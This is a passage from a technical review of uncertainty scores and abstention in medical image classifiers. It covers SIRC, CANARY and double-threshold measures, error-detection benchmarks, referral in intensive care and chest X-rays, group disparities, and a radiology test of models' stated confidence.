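With π = 10% and *m* = 1.18, the ratio is 2.8. If the classifier estimates *m* as 1.10 instead, the ratio is 2.0, so the error in the ratio is ten times the error in *m*. This factor increases as unfamiliar cases become rarer.

The unfamiliar cases in the records also have to resemble the ones that will appear in use. Narasimhan and colleagues found that the method trained on the mixture was often the best when the unfamiliar photographs in training and testing were of the same kind, but that methods using only familiar data often did better than it when the kinds differed.

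With a poor estimate of the density ratio, the theoretically best rule can perform worse than confidence alone. In one test, Narasimhan and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs, with images of colorectal tissue as the unfamiliar inputs. They measured the average penalty for mistakes across all referral rates, where lower is better. Confidence alone scored 0.218. They then used the same formula to combine confidence with each of two other scores. A measure of how far the features strayed from their usual directions improved the result to 0.149, but a measure based on the features' overall size worsened it to 0.283.

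### SIRC, an earlier heuristic

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) proposes a cautious way to combine two scores, motivated by the observation that better out-of-distribution detection can make abstention worse. A detector is judged on how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and it can improve partly by making misclassified familiar inputs look more like correctly classified ones. An abstaining model should refer both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs, so it needs to separate both from the correctly classified ones.

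They found this pattern with the energy score on photographs. It detected unfamiliar pictures better than softmax confidence did, but only because it gave the model's mistakes scores closer to those of its correct answers. It separated unfamiliar pictures from correct answers no better than confidence did, so it was worse for deciding when to abstain.

Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), multiplies the model's doubt by a penalty for unfamiliarity:

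$$(1 - \text{confidence}) \times \left(1 + e^{-(s-a)/\sigma}\right)$$

Here *s* is a second score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs, σ is its standard deviation among familiar cases, and *a* is three standard deviations below the average for those cases. An average familiar case has its doubt multiplied by 1.05, so its rank depends almost entirely on confidence. The factor is 2 at three standard deviations below average and 21 at six. A prediction with 99% confidence but a score six standard deviations below average therefore ranks with an average familiar case at about 80% confidence. Developers can set *a* and σ from familiar data.

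Multiplying the scores works less well when the model is nearly certain. The patient in the earlier two-feature example had a 99.97% probability of pneumonia despite lying far from both classes. If that patient's second score were six standard deviations below average, SIRC would still rank the prediction level with an ordinary one made at 99.4% confidence. With an additive rule, a large enough density ratio can trigger a referral however confident the model is.

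Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both show that SIRC does not have the optimal form. Xia and Bouganis had rejected a simple sum because, in their plots, it could detect more unfamiliar images only by becoming much worse at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. These findings are compatible because a sum is optimal when its second term is the true density ratio, but the scores that developers can compute are only loosely related to that ratio. Narasimhan et al. acknowledge that when the estimated ratio is inaccurate, their rule often does worse than SIRC with the same estimate.

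*Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares how common an input is among the model's correct predictions with how common it is among its wrong ones, whatever the cause of the error. This removes the need to combine two scores and matches the aim of abstention more directly, but a hospital would still need to estimate what future wrong predictions look like.

Any merged score hides the reason for a referral. Xia and Bouganis point out that a system need not distinguish misclassified from unfamiliar inputs if it rejects both. In a clinic, however, the right response to a flag depends on its cause. A system can use the merged score to decide and still show the clinician the separate scores.

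### Measuring two thresholds together

Researchers usually evaluate error detection and out-of-distribution detection separately, which makes it hard to compare complete systems. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures for evaluating systems that accept a case only if it passes both a confidence check and an unfamiliarity check.

DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring", is based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted cases that are familiar and correctly classified. Recall is the share of all familiar cases that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. Suppose that a test contains 1,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar cases, and the gates accept 850 familiar cases, 800 of them correctly classified, and 20 unfamiliar ones. Precision is 800 / 870, or 92%, and recall is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. The F1 score combines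 them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.86$$

DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test. Computing it therefore requires choosing the thresholds after seeing the test results, which a hospital cannot do.

DS-AURC summarises performance over all levels of coverage, here meaning the share of familiar cases that the system accepts. Different pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so the measure takes the pair with the lowest selective risk at each level and averages those risks. It therefore also chooses the thresholds in hindsight. Every accepted unfamiliar case counts as an error. In the example, coverage is 85% and selective risk is 70 / 870, or 8%. Lower values of DS-AURC are better.

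Two gates can never do worse than one on either measure, because the second threshold can be set loose enough to reject nothing. Double scoring should therefore be judged by the size of its gain, not by the fact that it at least matches single scoring in every test. Li and colleagues measured this gain on ordinary photographs, adding many different second scores to softmax confidence. The table gives the average selective risk with confidence alone and with the best second score in each test.

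| Familiar photographs | Unfamiliar photographs | Confidence alone | With the best second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | Near-OOD | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | Far-OOD | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet (larger pictures) | Near-OOD | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet (larger pictures) | Far-OOD | 9.8% | 7.7% |

The gains were clear for far-OOD pictures and small for near-OOD ones. For the small pictures, the best second score raised DS-F1 by 2.1 points out of 100 in the far-OOD test and 0.3 in the near-OOD test. These figures are optimistic because both the thresholds and the best score were chosen with hindsight. If medical images behave similarly, a second score would help most with a scan of the wrong organ and least with a rare disease on an otherwise ordinary scan.

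In a further experiment, Li and colleagues set the thresholds in advance, as a hospital would have to. They chose them using one set of unfamiliar pictures and tested them on handwritten digits.

| Check | F1 with thresholds set in advance | F1 with the best thresholds in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Detector only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With realistic thresholds, using both checks improved performance by 1.1 points over using the better one alone. Choosing the thresholds without hindsight lowered the pair's performance by 5.9 points, so in this test the choice of thresholds mattered more than the number of checks.

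Li and colleagues argue that a single score can hardly serve both purposes. The theory supports this only for scores that measure one thing, such as confidence or distance. A single score that summed the true expected error and the true density ratio would perform at least as well as any pair of gates on those quantities. The practical advantage of gates is that they require neither a common scale for the scores nor an accurate estimate of the density ratio.

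### Why a second score often repeats the first

A detector can find errors well by itself and still add almost nothing when combined with softmax confidence. Shin and Kim (2026) investigated why in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, using networks that classify photographs.

At first sight, a second score should be able to add a lot of information to confidence. One of their networks describes each photograph with 768 features, and confidence is a single number computed from them. For any given photograph, a small change in the features affects confidence mainly through its component along one direction, and small changes along the 767 directions perpendicular to it have almost no effect.

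Shin and Kim built many distance-based detectors that differed in three design choices and measured how well each found the network's errors. The most important choice was whether to compare a photograph with training examples of the predicted class or with all training examples. Comparing within the class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the detector was used alone. When they combined the detector with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on every network they tried.

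Their explanation is that a distance from the predicted class mostly measures how clearly the input belongs to that class, which confidence already measures. In the earlier two-feature pneumonia model, only distance along the second feature can add information, because the probability does not depend on that feature.

The signal that survived came from the equivalent of that second feature. Their detector, CANARY, finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training pictures vary most and removes them from a new picture's features, leaving a residual. The score is the distance from this residual to the 100th nearest residual among training pictures of the predicted class. A high score means that the picture is unusual for that class in ways that do little to distinguish the classes.

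CANARY converts both scores to a common scale before combining them. The residual score *s<sub>r</sub>* is the share of correctly classified validation pictures with a larger distance, and the confidence score *s<sub>m</sub>* is calculated in a similar way, so that low values are suspicious in both. The combined score is

$$w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

with a weight *w* that developers choose on familiar data. With *w* = 0.8, a picture with ordinary confidence (*s<sub>m</sub>* = 0.5) but a very unusual residual (*s<sub>r</sub>* = 0.01) scores −1.48. One with lower confidence (0.2) and an ordinary residual (0.5) scores −1.43, so the system would refer the first slightly sooner. The chosen weights on the main networks ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, which means that confidence still dominated.

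Comparing within the class was still somewhat useful after the scores were combined. On a collection of unusually difficult natural photographs, the within-class residual improved on confidence for every network, while comparing with all training pictures helped less and made the ranking worse on one network.

CANARY matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests, and the three losses were negligible. SIRC with a residual score did so in 289. Most improvements were small. On the altered and unusual photographs, CANARY raised average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 on the network where it helped least and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the one where it helped most. The gains were larger where confidence alone ranked errors poorly. A developer can therefore check how well confidence performs on familiar validation cases before deciding whether to add a second score.

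The photographs were blurred, redrawn or otherwise unusual, but they still showed objects from classes the networks had been trained on. The study therefore measured how well the scores detected wrong answers among those classes, not how well they detected a disease absent from the training data, where a distance score might add more. Shin and Kim tested only non-medical images and leave medical imaging to future work. They also note that CANARY cannot detect an input that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect.

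## Benchmarks on familiar data: how well routine errors are caught

To test how well an uncertainty score catches routine errors, researchers set aside part of a labelled dataset before training. The trained model classifies these held-out cases, which resemble the training data, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. They then rank the cases by score and count the wrong answers among those the system would refer. If the score is useless, referring 20% of cases removes only about 20% of the errors, and the error rate among the rest stays the same.

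Selective risk depends partly on the model's overall accuracy. If one model is wrong on 5% of cases and another on 10%, the first has the lower selective risk even when both refer cases at random. Many studies therefore also report an AUROC for error detection, with the model's errors as the positive cases.

### Softmax confidence as the score to beat

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared how well nine widely used scores detected classification errors on six medical datasets. The scores included softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and other Bayesian approximations, deep ensembles, distances between features, and a second network trained to estimate the probability that the first had given to the correct class. The images ranged from tissue slides shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels to full retinal photographs. None of the more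 advanced scores consistently detected errors better than softmax confidence.

Earlier researchers mostly promoted these scores for improving calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but neither advantage reliably made the scores better at catching routine errors. In a simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, two models that ranked the same answers in the same order of confidence had expected calibration errors of 2% and 45%, but both detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82.

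An advanced score could still outperform softmax confidence on a particular dataset. A developer has to test both on local cases to find out, because the advanced score's results on other datasets are a poor guide.

### Newer Bayesian scores

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* (Güneş, 2026) compared softmax confidence with separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Mamba is a type of network that reads an image patch by patch and updates an internal memory at each step. Güneş added learned variances to that memory, so a single pass produces a diagnosis and both uncertainty estimates. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the model's errors.

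| Score | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.714 | 0.830 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.374 | 0.440 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The epistemic score did worse than guessing because it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a skin clinic wanted an error rate of at most 10%, the model could answer 31% of cases using softmax confidence but only 0.3% using the epistemic score. The aleatoric score was nearly the same for every image, so it could not rank cases.

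Güneş attributes much of this to the design. The network computes its diagnosis and its uncertainty from the same condensed features, and the epistemic estimate reduces each layer's input to a single number. The method is also just a rough approximation of a Bayesian posterior, and the X-ray test had only 202 images. The result is therefore evidence against this kind of approximation more than against Bayesian methods in general.

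In a model trained to recognise organs on CT scans, the same kind of epistemic score had almost no correlation with errors (0.01), but it separated skin photographs from CT scans with an AUROC of 0.978, against 0.776 for softmax confidence. On tissue slides, softmax confidence did better, with 0.881 against 0.733 for the epistemic score.

Monte Carlo dropout did not help identify the model's mistakes in *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, although Sunitha and Vellingiri (2026) had expected it to. The model sorted small images of lung tissue, called tiles, into benign tissue and two types of cancer. The average spread across dropout passes was 0.0269 for the 2,136 test tiles it classified correctly and 0.0261 for the 114 it classified wrongly, so referring the most uncertain tiles did not preferentially remove errors.

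The researchers attribute this partly to three training techniques that discourage high confidence: giving easy examples less weight, softening the labels, and blending images together. These pulled the probabilities for easy and hard tiles towards the middle, which reduced how much they could vary between passes. Dropout, which switched off 30% of units, also changed the network's output very little. The researchers suggest using entropy or mutual information instead of the spread, and either stronger dropout or a small ensemble.

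The model still ranked tiles very well by class probability, with an average AUROC of 0.989 for diagnosis, so a threshold on the averaged probability might have caught errors that the spread missed. Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of the already underconfident model, raising its ECE from 25% to 33%. Another weakness of the dataset is that its creators produced the 15,000 lung images by altering a smaller set of originals, so a random split can put versions of the same original in both the training and the test data.

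### How many errors a fixed cut-off catches

A high AUROC does not tell a hospital where to set the cut-off, or how many errors will remain once it has. Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, tested a single cut-off on 2,303 image slices from 410 patients. They ran each slice through the network 50 times with dropout and turned the variance *D* of the 50 probabilities into a confidence score:

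$$C = 1 - \frac{D}{0.25}$$

The variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the passes give 0 and half give 1, so *C* runs from 0 to 1. The system rejected slices with *C* below 0.8, meaning those whose predictions had a standard deviation above about 22 percentage points. It rejected 442 slices (19.2%), and accuracy rose from 79.3% on all slices to 94.6% on those it kept. Only 2 of the 101 remaining errors were missed cancers.

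These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose 0.8 after repeated experiments and had no separate group of patients to test it on. A two-class model should be right on about half of its doubtful answers, but this one was oddly right on only 65 of the rejected slices, and reversing its answers would have made 85% of them correct. Hao and colleagues do not explain this pattern, and it may not recur elsewhere.

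They also compare the 94.6% with a senior radiologist's 90.8%, but the radiologist's figure covers all the slices, including those on which the model abstained. The rejection rate for slices is also not the same as the referral rate for patients. Patients had an average of 5.6 slices each, so roughly 70% of them would have at least one rejected slice if rejections fell at random. The real share would be lower if rejections clustered in the same patients.

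In a stricter test, researchers fix the cut-offs before looking at the test cases. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning*. HER2 is a protein that helps doctors choose breast cancer treatment, and pathologists grade it on a four-step scale. The uncertainty score combined the confidence and the stability of 256 dropout passes. The team chose one cut-off for each grade on validation data, then applied the cut-offs to 412 tissue samples from patients whose samples were not used in training.

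The system rejected 30.4% of the wrong answers and 7.2% of the right ones, and accuracy on the rest was 84.9%, up from 80.8% overall. Because right answers were far more common, it rejected about 24 of each. With looser cut-offs, it rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. Some of the remaining errors may reflect doubt about the correct grade, since three pathologists agreed exactly on only 75.9% of the samples.

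Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, combined two checks in a model that processes images and text. The system abstained if softmax confidence was below 0.6 or predictive entropy was above 1.0. It withheld 18 of 1,000 answers, 12 of which were wrong. The rule achieved about two thirds of the reduction in selective risk that would have been possible if all 18 withheld answers had been wrong.

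| Test | Referred | Errors caught | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI | 442 of 2,303 | 377 of 478 (79%) | 20.8% | 5.4% |
| HER2 grading | About 48 of 412 | About 24 of 79 (30%) | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| Brain MRI | 18 of 1,000 | 12 of 34 (35%) | 3.4% | 2.2% |

In all three tests, the referred cases contained far more errors than a random selection would. But the cut-offs fixed in advance missed 70% of the errors, and the brain MRI rule missed 65%. The tasks and referral rates differ too much to rank the methods from the table.

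The brain MRI study cannot show whether its second check added anything. Alshamlan did not keep the individual probabilities, so she could not test confidence and entropy separately, and the records do not show which data she used to choose the cut-offs. The two checks probably overlapped heavily. In a four-class model with entropy in nats, for example, a prediction above 67% confidence cannot have an entropy above 1.0, so the entropy check could add only cases with a confidence between 60% and 67%.

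### When abstention seemed to make an intensive-care model worse

The results so far come from models that choose one diagnosis per image. An intensive-care patient can have several conditions at once, some of them rare. Lechuga López, Farah Shamout and Tim Rudner tested abstention on 25 such conditions, including acute kidney failure and coronary artery disease. Their main model, MedFuse, combines a network that processes a patient's measurements over time with one for chest X-rays. They also tested two other ways of combining these data, DrFuse and MeTra, and models that used only one source.

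For each condition, the model abstained on the patients with the highest predictive entropy. The researchers then calculated how well it ranked the remaining patients by risk. They repeated this over a range of cut-offs and summarised the results as a "selective AUROC". If abstention removes the cases the model handles worst, this figure should be higher than the ordinary AUROC.

| Model | AUROC on all patients | Selective AUROC | Expected calibration error |
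|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4% |
| Chest X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4% |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3% |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5% |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% |
| MedFuse, reweighted | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9% |

It was lower for every model trained in the ordinary way. Combining records with X-rays improved the ranking of patients but did not solve the problem with abstention.

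Lechuga López traces the failure to miscalibration that differs between patients with and without a condition. MedFuse's average calibration error was only 2.1%, but when calculated separately, it was 49% for patients who had the condition and 9% for those who did not. The model often confidently predicted that patients with rare conditions did not have them, so an entropy threshold kept those wrong predictions. In all three combined models, selective AUROC tended to be lower for conditions with larger calibration errors among the patients who had them. For three conditions with low and balanced errors, abstention worked as intended.

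The split figures can mislead because they group patients by a diagnosis that nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. Suppose that 6% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a risk of 6%. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but it predicts "no" with 94% confidence for every patient, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 94 points among those who have the condition and 6 points among those who do not. MedFuse's figures for one group of respiratory diseases were similar, at 92% and 5.5%, with an overall error of 0.7%.

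Some of what the study calls miscalibration may therefore be a failure to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. The danger to patients is the same, since the missed diagnoses still pass the entropy check. But while recalibration can correct wrong probabilities, a model that cannot distinguish the two groups needs more informative data or better training.

Temperature scaling left MedFuse's selective AUROC at 0.705, as expected, because it does not change how a two-class model ranks its cases. The researchers then reweighted the training objective to penalize missed rare conditions more heavily. Selective AUROC rose to 0.764, above the ordinary AUROC, but the overall calibration error more than doubled. A hospital with cost-based thresholds would have to correct the new probabilities before using them.

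Reweighting only partly solved the problem. Lechuga López reports that the gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely statistically significant, and that larger error among patients with a condition was still associated with worse abstention. All the results come from one collection of intensive-care data.

### Why AUROC can fall when abstention removes errors

Abstention changes the mix of patients, and AUROC depends on which ill and healthy patients remain to be compared, so a lower selective AUROC does not prove that abstention kept more errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model divides 1,000 patients into three groups.

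| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |

If the model predicts disease at a risk of 50% or more, it misses 26 patients and raises 50 false alarms, an error rate of 7.6%. If the hospital then refers the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 50%, who have the highest entropy, the error rate among the other 900 falls to 2.9%, but the AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.64. The AUROC falls because the referred group includes the 50 ill patients whom the model ranked highest, and the remaining ill patients are much harder to tell from healthy ones.

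This effect could explain part of the fall in intensive care, where rare conditions leave most patients with a low predicted risk. Lechuga López found that selective AUROC collapsed at extreme cut-offs, when nearly all the remaining patients belonged to one class. With so few ill patients left, the estimate also becomes unstable. Selective risk at a fixed decision threshold would show more directly whether errors remained after abstention.

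Selective risk can also mislead. After abstention, the model in the example has an error rate of only 2.9%, but it misses every ill patient among the cases it still classifies. Before abstention, it detected 50 of 76 ill patients. A hospital therefore also needs the sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model detects) and the specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, falls from 80% to 50% in the example.

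In a chest X-ray study that used this stricter measure, abstaining on 30% of predictions raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points for four findings, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*. Yesil's source is an article in *Scientific Reports*. A preprint by Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, has the same method and datasets and appears to be an earlier version of that article.

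A summary of a revised manuscript, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), gives a wider range of 4 to 9 points on the same test set of 11,212 images. The smallest gain changed between versions, but both report that all four findings improved.

The preprint compared abstention based on entropy with abstention based on confidence intervals, and entropy gave the higher average AUROC. For a yes-or-no finding, an entropy cut-off is equivalent to a probability threshold, so this result fits what Bernhardt and colleagues found in 2022.

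The system abstains on each finding separately, so it can rule out one disease and leave another to the radiologist. This keeps more of the model's answers but may save less work than 70% coverage suggests. If abstentions on the four findings were independent, only 24% of X-rays would receive all four answers, and a radiologist would have to read the rest.

### Whether abstention widens gaps between patient groups

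An overall gain in accuracy can also hide a loss for one group of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined abstention on several image and text datasets, including chest X-rays. Abstention usually raised average accuracy, but it could widen the gap between groups and even lower accuracy in the group where it was already lowest.

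The cause is often a shortcut learned in training. Suppose most patients with fluid around the lungs also have a support device, such as a tube, visible on the X-ray. A model may learn to rely on the device and then, with high confidence, rule out fluid in patients who have fluid but no device. Suppose it classifies 100 patients in such a group, getting 60 right with modest confidence and 40 wrong with high confidence. Referring the 20 least certain cases removes only correct answers, so the error rate among the remaining 80 rises from 40% to 50%.

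Jones and colleagues also showed mathematically that, under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, the effect of abstention on a group depends largely on the model's accuracy before abstention. Abstention tends to help groups for which the model is mostly right and harm those for which it is mostly wrong. When training methods first made accuracy more equal across groups, abstention helped every group. Developers should therefore look for groups with low accuracy before adding a threshold.

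The intensive-care results suggest that patients with a rare disease can be such a group. But low accuracy does not always lead to harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training images. When the model answered only the 25% of cases it was most certain about, accuracy rose from 68% to 85%, sensitivity from 46% to 61%, and specificity from 84.5% to 98.5%.

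With abstention, accuracy rose in both groups, but the gap between them barely changed, from about 38 percentage points to 37. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal images on which it was most certain. Its 85% accuracy came mainly from correctly classifying normal images, so a "normal" result would still need checking.

In the HER2 test, Shen and colleagues found that the system rejected correct answers at fairly similar rates across the four grades, between 5.5% and 8.3%. These comparisons are between diagnoses, so they don't show whether abstention works equally well for men and women, or for younger and older patients.

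### General-purpose models that state their own confidence

A hospital can apply a threshold to the confidence that a general-purpose model states in words or numbers, even without access to its softmax outputs. RadLE 2.0, a radiology test, measured how well this works. According to The Decoder, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4. A correct answer earned more points the higher the stated confidence, a wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one would have earned, and "I don't know" scored zero.

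Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence, Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct diagnoses, and Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a radiologist. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone might therefore not get the one that best recognises when to defer.

Models' accuracy has also improved faster than their ability to abstain. In the first version of the test, released in September 2025, radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%. By the second version, the strongest models nearly matched radiologists on accuracy, but not on the score that also takes confidence into account.

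If the scoring always penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, a model raises its average score by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and raises it most by reporting full confidence each time. Where a missed disease does far more harm than a referral, a hospital would want the model to abstain much more often than this scoring encourages. The models that lost points by guessing would therefore do even worse if the scoring reflected clinical harm.

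## Benchmarks on unfamiliar patients, hospitals and devices

A score that detects routine errors at the training hospital may still fail to flag a type of patient absent from the training data. To test for this, researchers need cases that differ from the training data but have a known correct diagnosis. They usually get these cases in one of two ways.

In the first design, researchers remove a group of patients or a disease from the training data and include it in the test data. The scanner and the laboratory stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the withheld group. But the researchers have to choose that group, and a detector that flags patients with epilepsy as unfamiliar may not flag patients with a disease nobody has described yet.

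The second design trains a model on one hospital's data and tests it on another's. This is closer to what happens when a hospital buys a model, but equipment, patients and diagnostic habits all change at once, so a detector can do well by reacting to the scanner even if the patients are much the same. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of the scanner in one test by using 449 slides of prostate tissue scanned on two different devices.

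### Intensive-care patients left out of training

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) applied both designs to intensive-care records. Its models predicted death in hospital from 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, taken over the first 48 hours. One dataset covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and the other, eICU, covered 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. The uncertainty scores came from single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and three kinds of ensemble. Most of the models predicted death with an AUROC of about 0.85.

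The researchers withheld one group at a time, defined by sex, ethnicity, type of admission or a diagnosis such as epilepsy or kidney failure. Almost every score failed to separate the withheld patients from the familiar ones. Two simple density models did better but also struggled. Newborns were the exception. They differed from the other patients on more measurements than any other group did, and checking the patient's age would also have identified them.

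Many measurements differed significantly between withheld and familiar patients, but individual patients can still be hard to tell apart. Suppose a measurement averages 0.2 standard deviations higher in the withheld group. With 1,000 patients in each group, that difference is statistically significant, yet the measurement separates individual patients with an AUROC of only 0.56. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted the records, the withheld patients were scattered among the familiar ones.

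When the models had not trained on emergency admissions, they ranked these patients by risk of death with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, and their uncertainty estimates were barely better than guessing at identifying the group. A hospital using such a model would have received worse predictions for these patients with no reliable warning.

Swapping the two datasets had the opposite result. Their records hardly overlapped when plotted together, and the density models were the best at detecting the change. Variational inference and one type of ensemble also detected it, but in only one direction. A perfect detector would have referred almost every patient at the new hospitals, even though the model predicted death about as well there as on the original dataset.

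### Measuring failures instead of unfamiliarity

In *Trust Issues*, then, the detectors missed the group that most needed flagging and most easily flagged patients who did not need it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that researchers often test for the wrong thing. Most work on out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch a classifier's mistakes but measures how well a score detects a change in the data. Whether an input counts as unfamiliar is partly a matter of opinion. If a model distinguishes apes from bears, people can disagree about whether an ape of an unseen species is unfamiliar, but the model's answer is either right or wrong.

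Their alternative averages the selective risk over every level of coverage, which penalises both a poor classifier and a poor score. They used it on general image collections to compare scores from several research fields, with changes ranging from mild corruption to new classes. Plain softmax confidence did best overall.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, extended this benchmark to four biomedical tasks. They compared nine scores, three of which appear in the table. The third, by DeVries and Taylor, comes from an extra output trained to estimate the network's confidence. The figures are average selective risks, so lower is better.

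| Task | Test images | Softmax confidence | Confidence averaged over dropout passes | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Familiar | 15.3% | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| | Another source | 23.1% | 22.1% | 23.5% |
| Skin lesions | Familiar | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| | Another clinic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| | Withheld lesion types | 49.3% | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| Cells under a microscope | Familiar | 13.3% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
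| | New batches | 32.4% | 31.8% | 51.4% |
| Lung nodules on CT | Familiar | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| | Withheld nodule types | 12.1% | 11.5% | 20.2% |

None of the nine scores reliably prevented silent failures. Averaging over dropout passes gave the best results overall, but its advantage over softmax confidence was small. The learned confidence score was the best of the three on familiar lung nodules and by far the worst on withheld types of nodule. On skin images, it outperformed every other score when the unfamiliar images came from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, but fell behind when they came from a clinic in Barcelona.

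The worst result in the table is a near-OOD failure. The skin model labelled lesions as benign or malignant, and the researchers had withheld one type of each from training. On those types, about half of the accepted answers were wrong on average, which is close to the error rate of random guessing. The withheld benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, which were signs of malignancy in the training images. None of the nine scores measured distance from the training data. A feature-based detector does, so it might have done better, except on lesions with the typical features of the wrong class.

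### Why the best detector changes with the test

Results like these make it risky to choose a detector from a single benchmark. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that some methods' performance varied drastically between detection tasks. They compared detectors on ordinary photographs, then tried the best ones on medical images.

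The fetal ultrasound study by Wong and colleagues shows one reason for this. They trained 160 models, covering eight uncertainty methods and four labelling tasks. The models that had learned to identify the scanner were best at detecting images from other hospitals. But the main model's own uncertainty was by far the best at detecting images from the original source that showed views outside that model's four classes, because training a network to recognise anatomy makes it sensitive to changes in anatomy.

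In a third test, both the view and the hospital were new, and the scanner models had a slight advantage. Wong and colleagues suggest that some of those images came from different ultrasound probes, which a scanner model would detect. A developer who ran only this test might conclude that scanner models detect unfamiliar anatomy well, when they were mostly detecting the equipment.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. Findings from large benchmarks of everyday photographs, such as those of animals and vehicles, did not carry over to these medical images. This limits how far a hospital can rely on detector rankings from those benchmarks.

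### Confidence and distance miss different cases

*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) tested whether the same score can find both unfamiliar images and wrong answers. The networks were trained on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. The unfamiliar images were 250 skin photographs with a ruler and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. Their diagnoses were still among the networks' classes, so each answer could be right or wrong. The table gives AUROCs for one of the two types of network tested.

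| Score | Detecting rulers | Detecting errors, skin | Detecting annotations | Detecting errors, breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Mutual information from dropout | 0.495 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.667 |
| Deep ensemble confidence | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

The distance score was much better at detecting the rulers and annotations, but on breast images it was hardly better than guessing at finding errors. The two Bayesian scores performed almost identically to softmax confidence on every measure, so adding one of them to a confidence threshold would have helped a hospital very little on these images. Adding a distance score would have given it new information.

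To find out why confidence scores failed to flag images with rulers, Anthony and Kamnitsas manually removed the ruler or annotation from each of the 478 images, filled the gap with other parts of the same image, and compared the model's answers before and after. Some artefacts had increased the model's confidence, possibly because they resembled patterns that the model associated with a diagnosis. In some images the model was right only when the artefact was present. Error-based measures count such an answer as a success, but the model could be wrong at a clinic that uses rulers for different patients.

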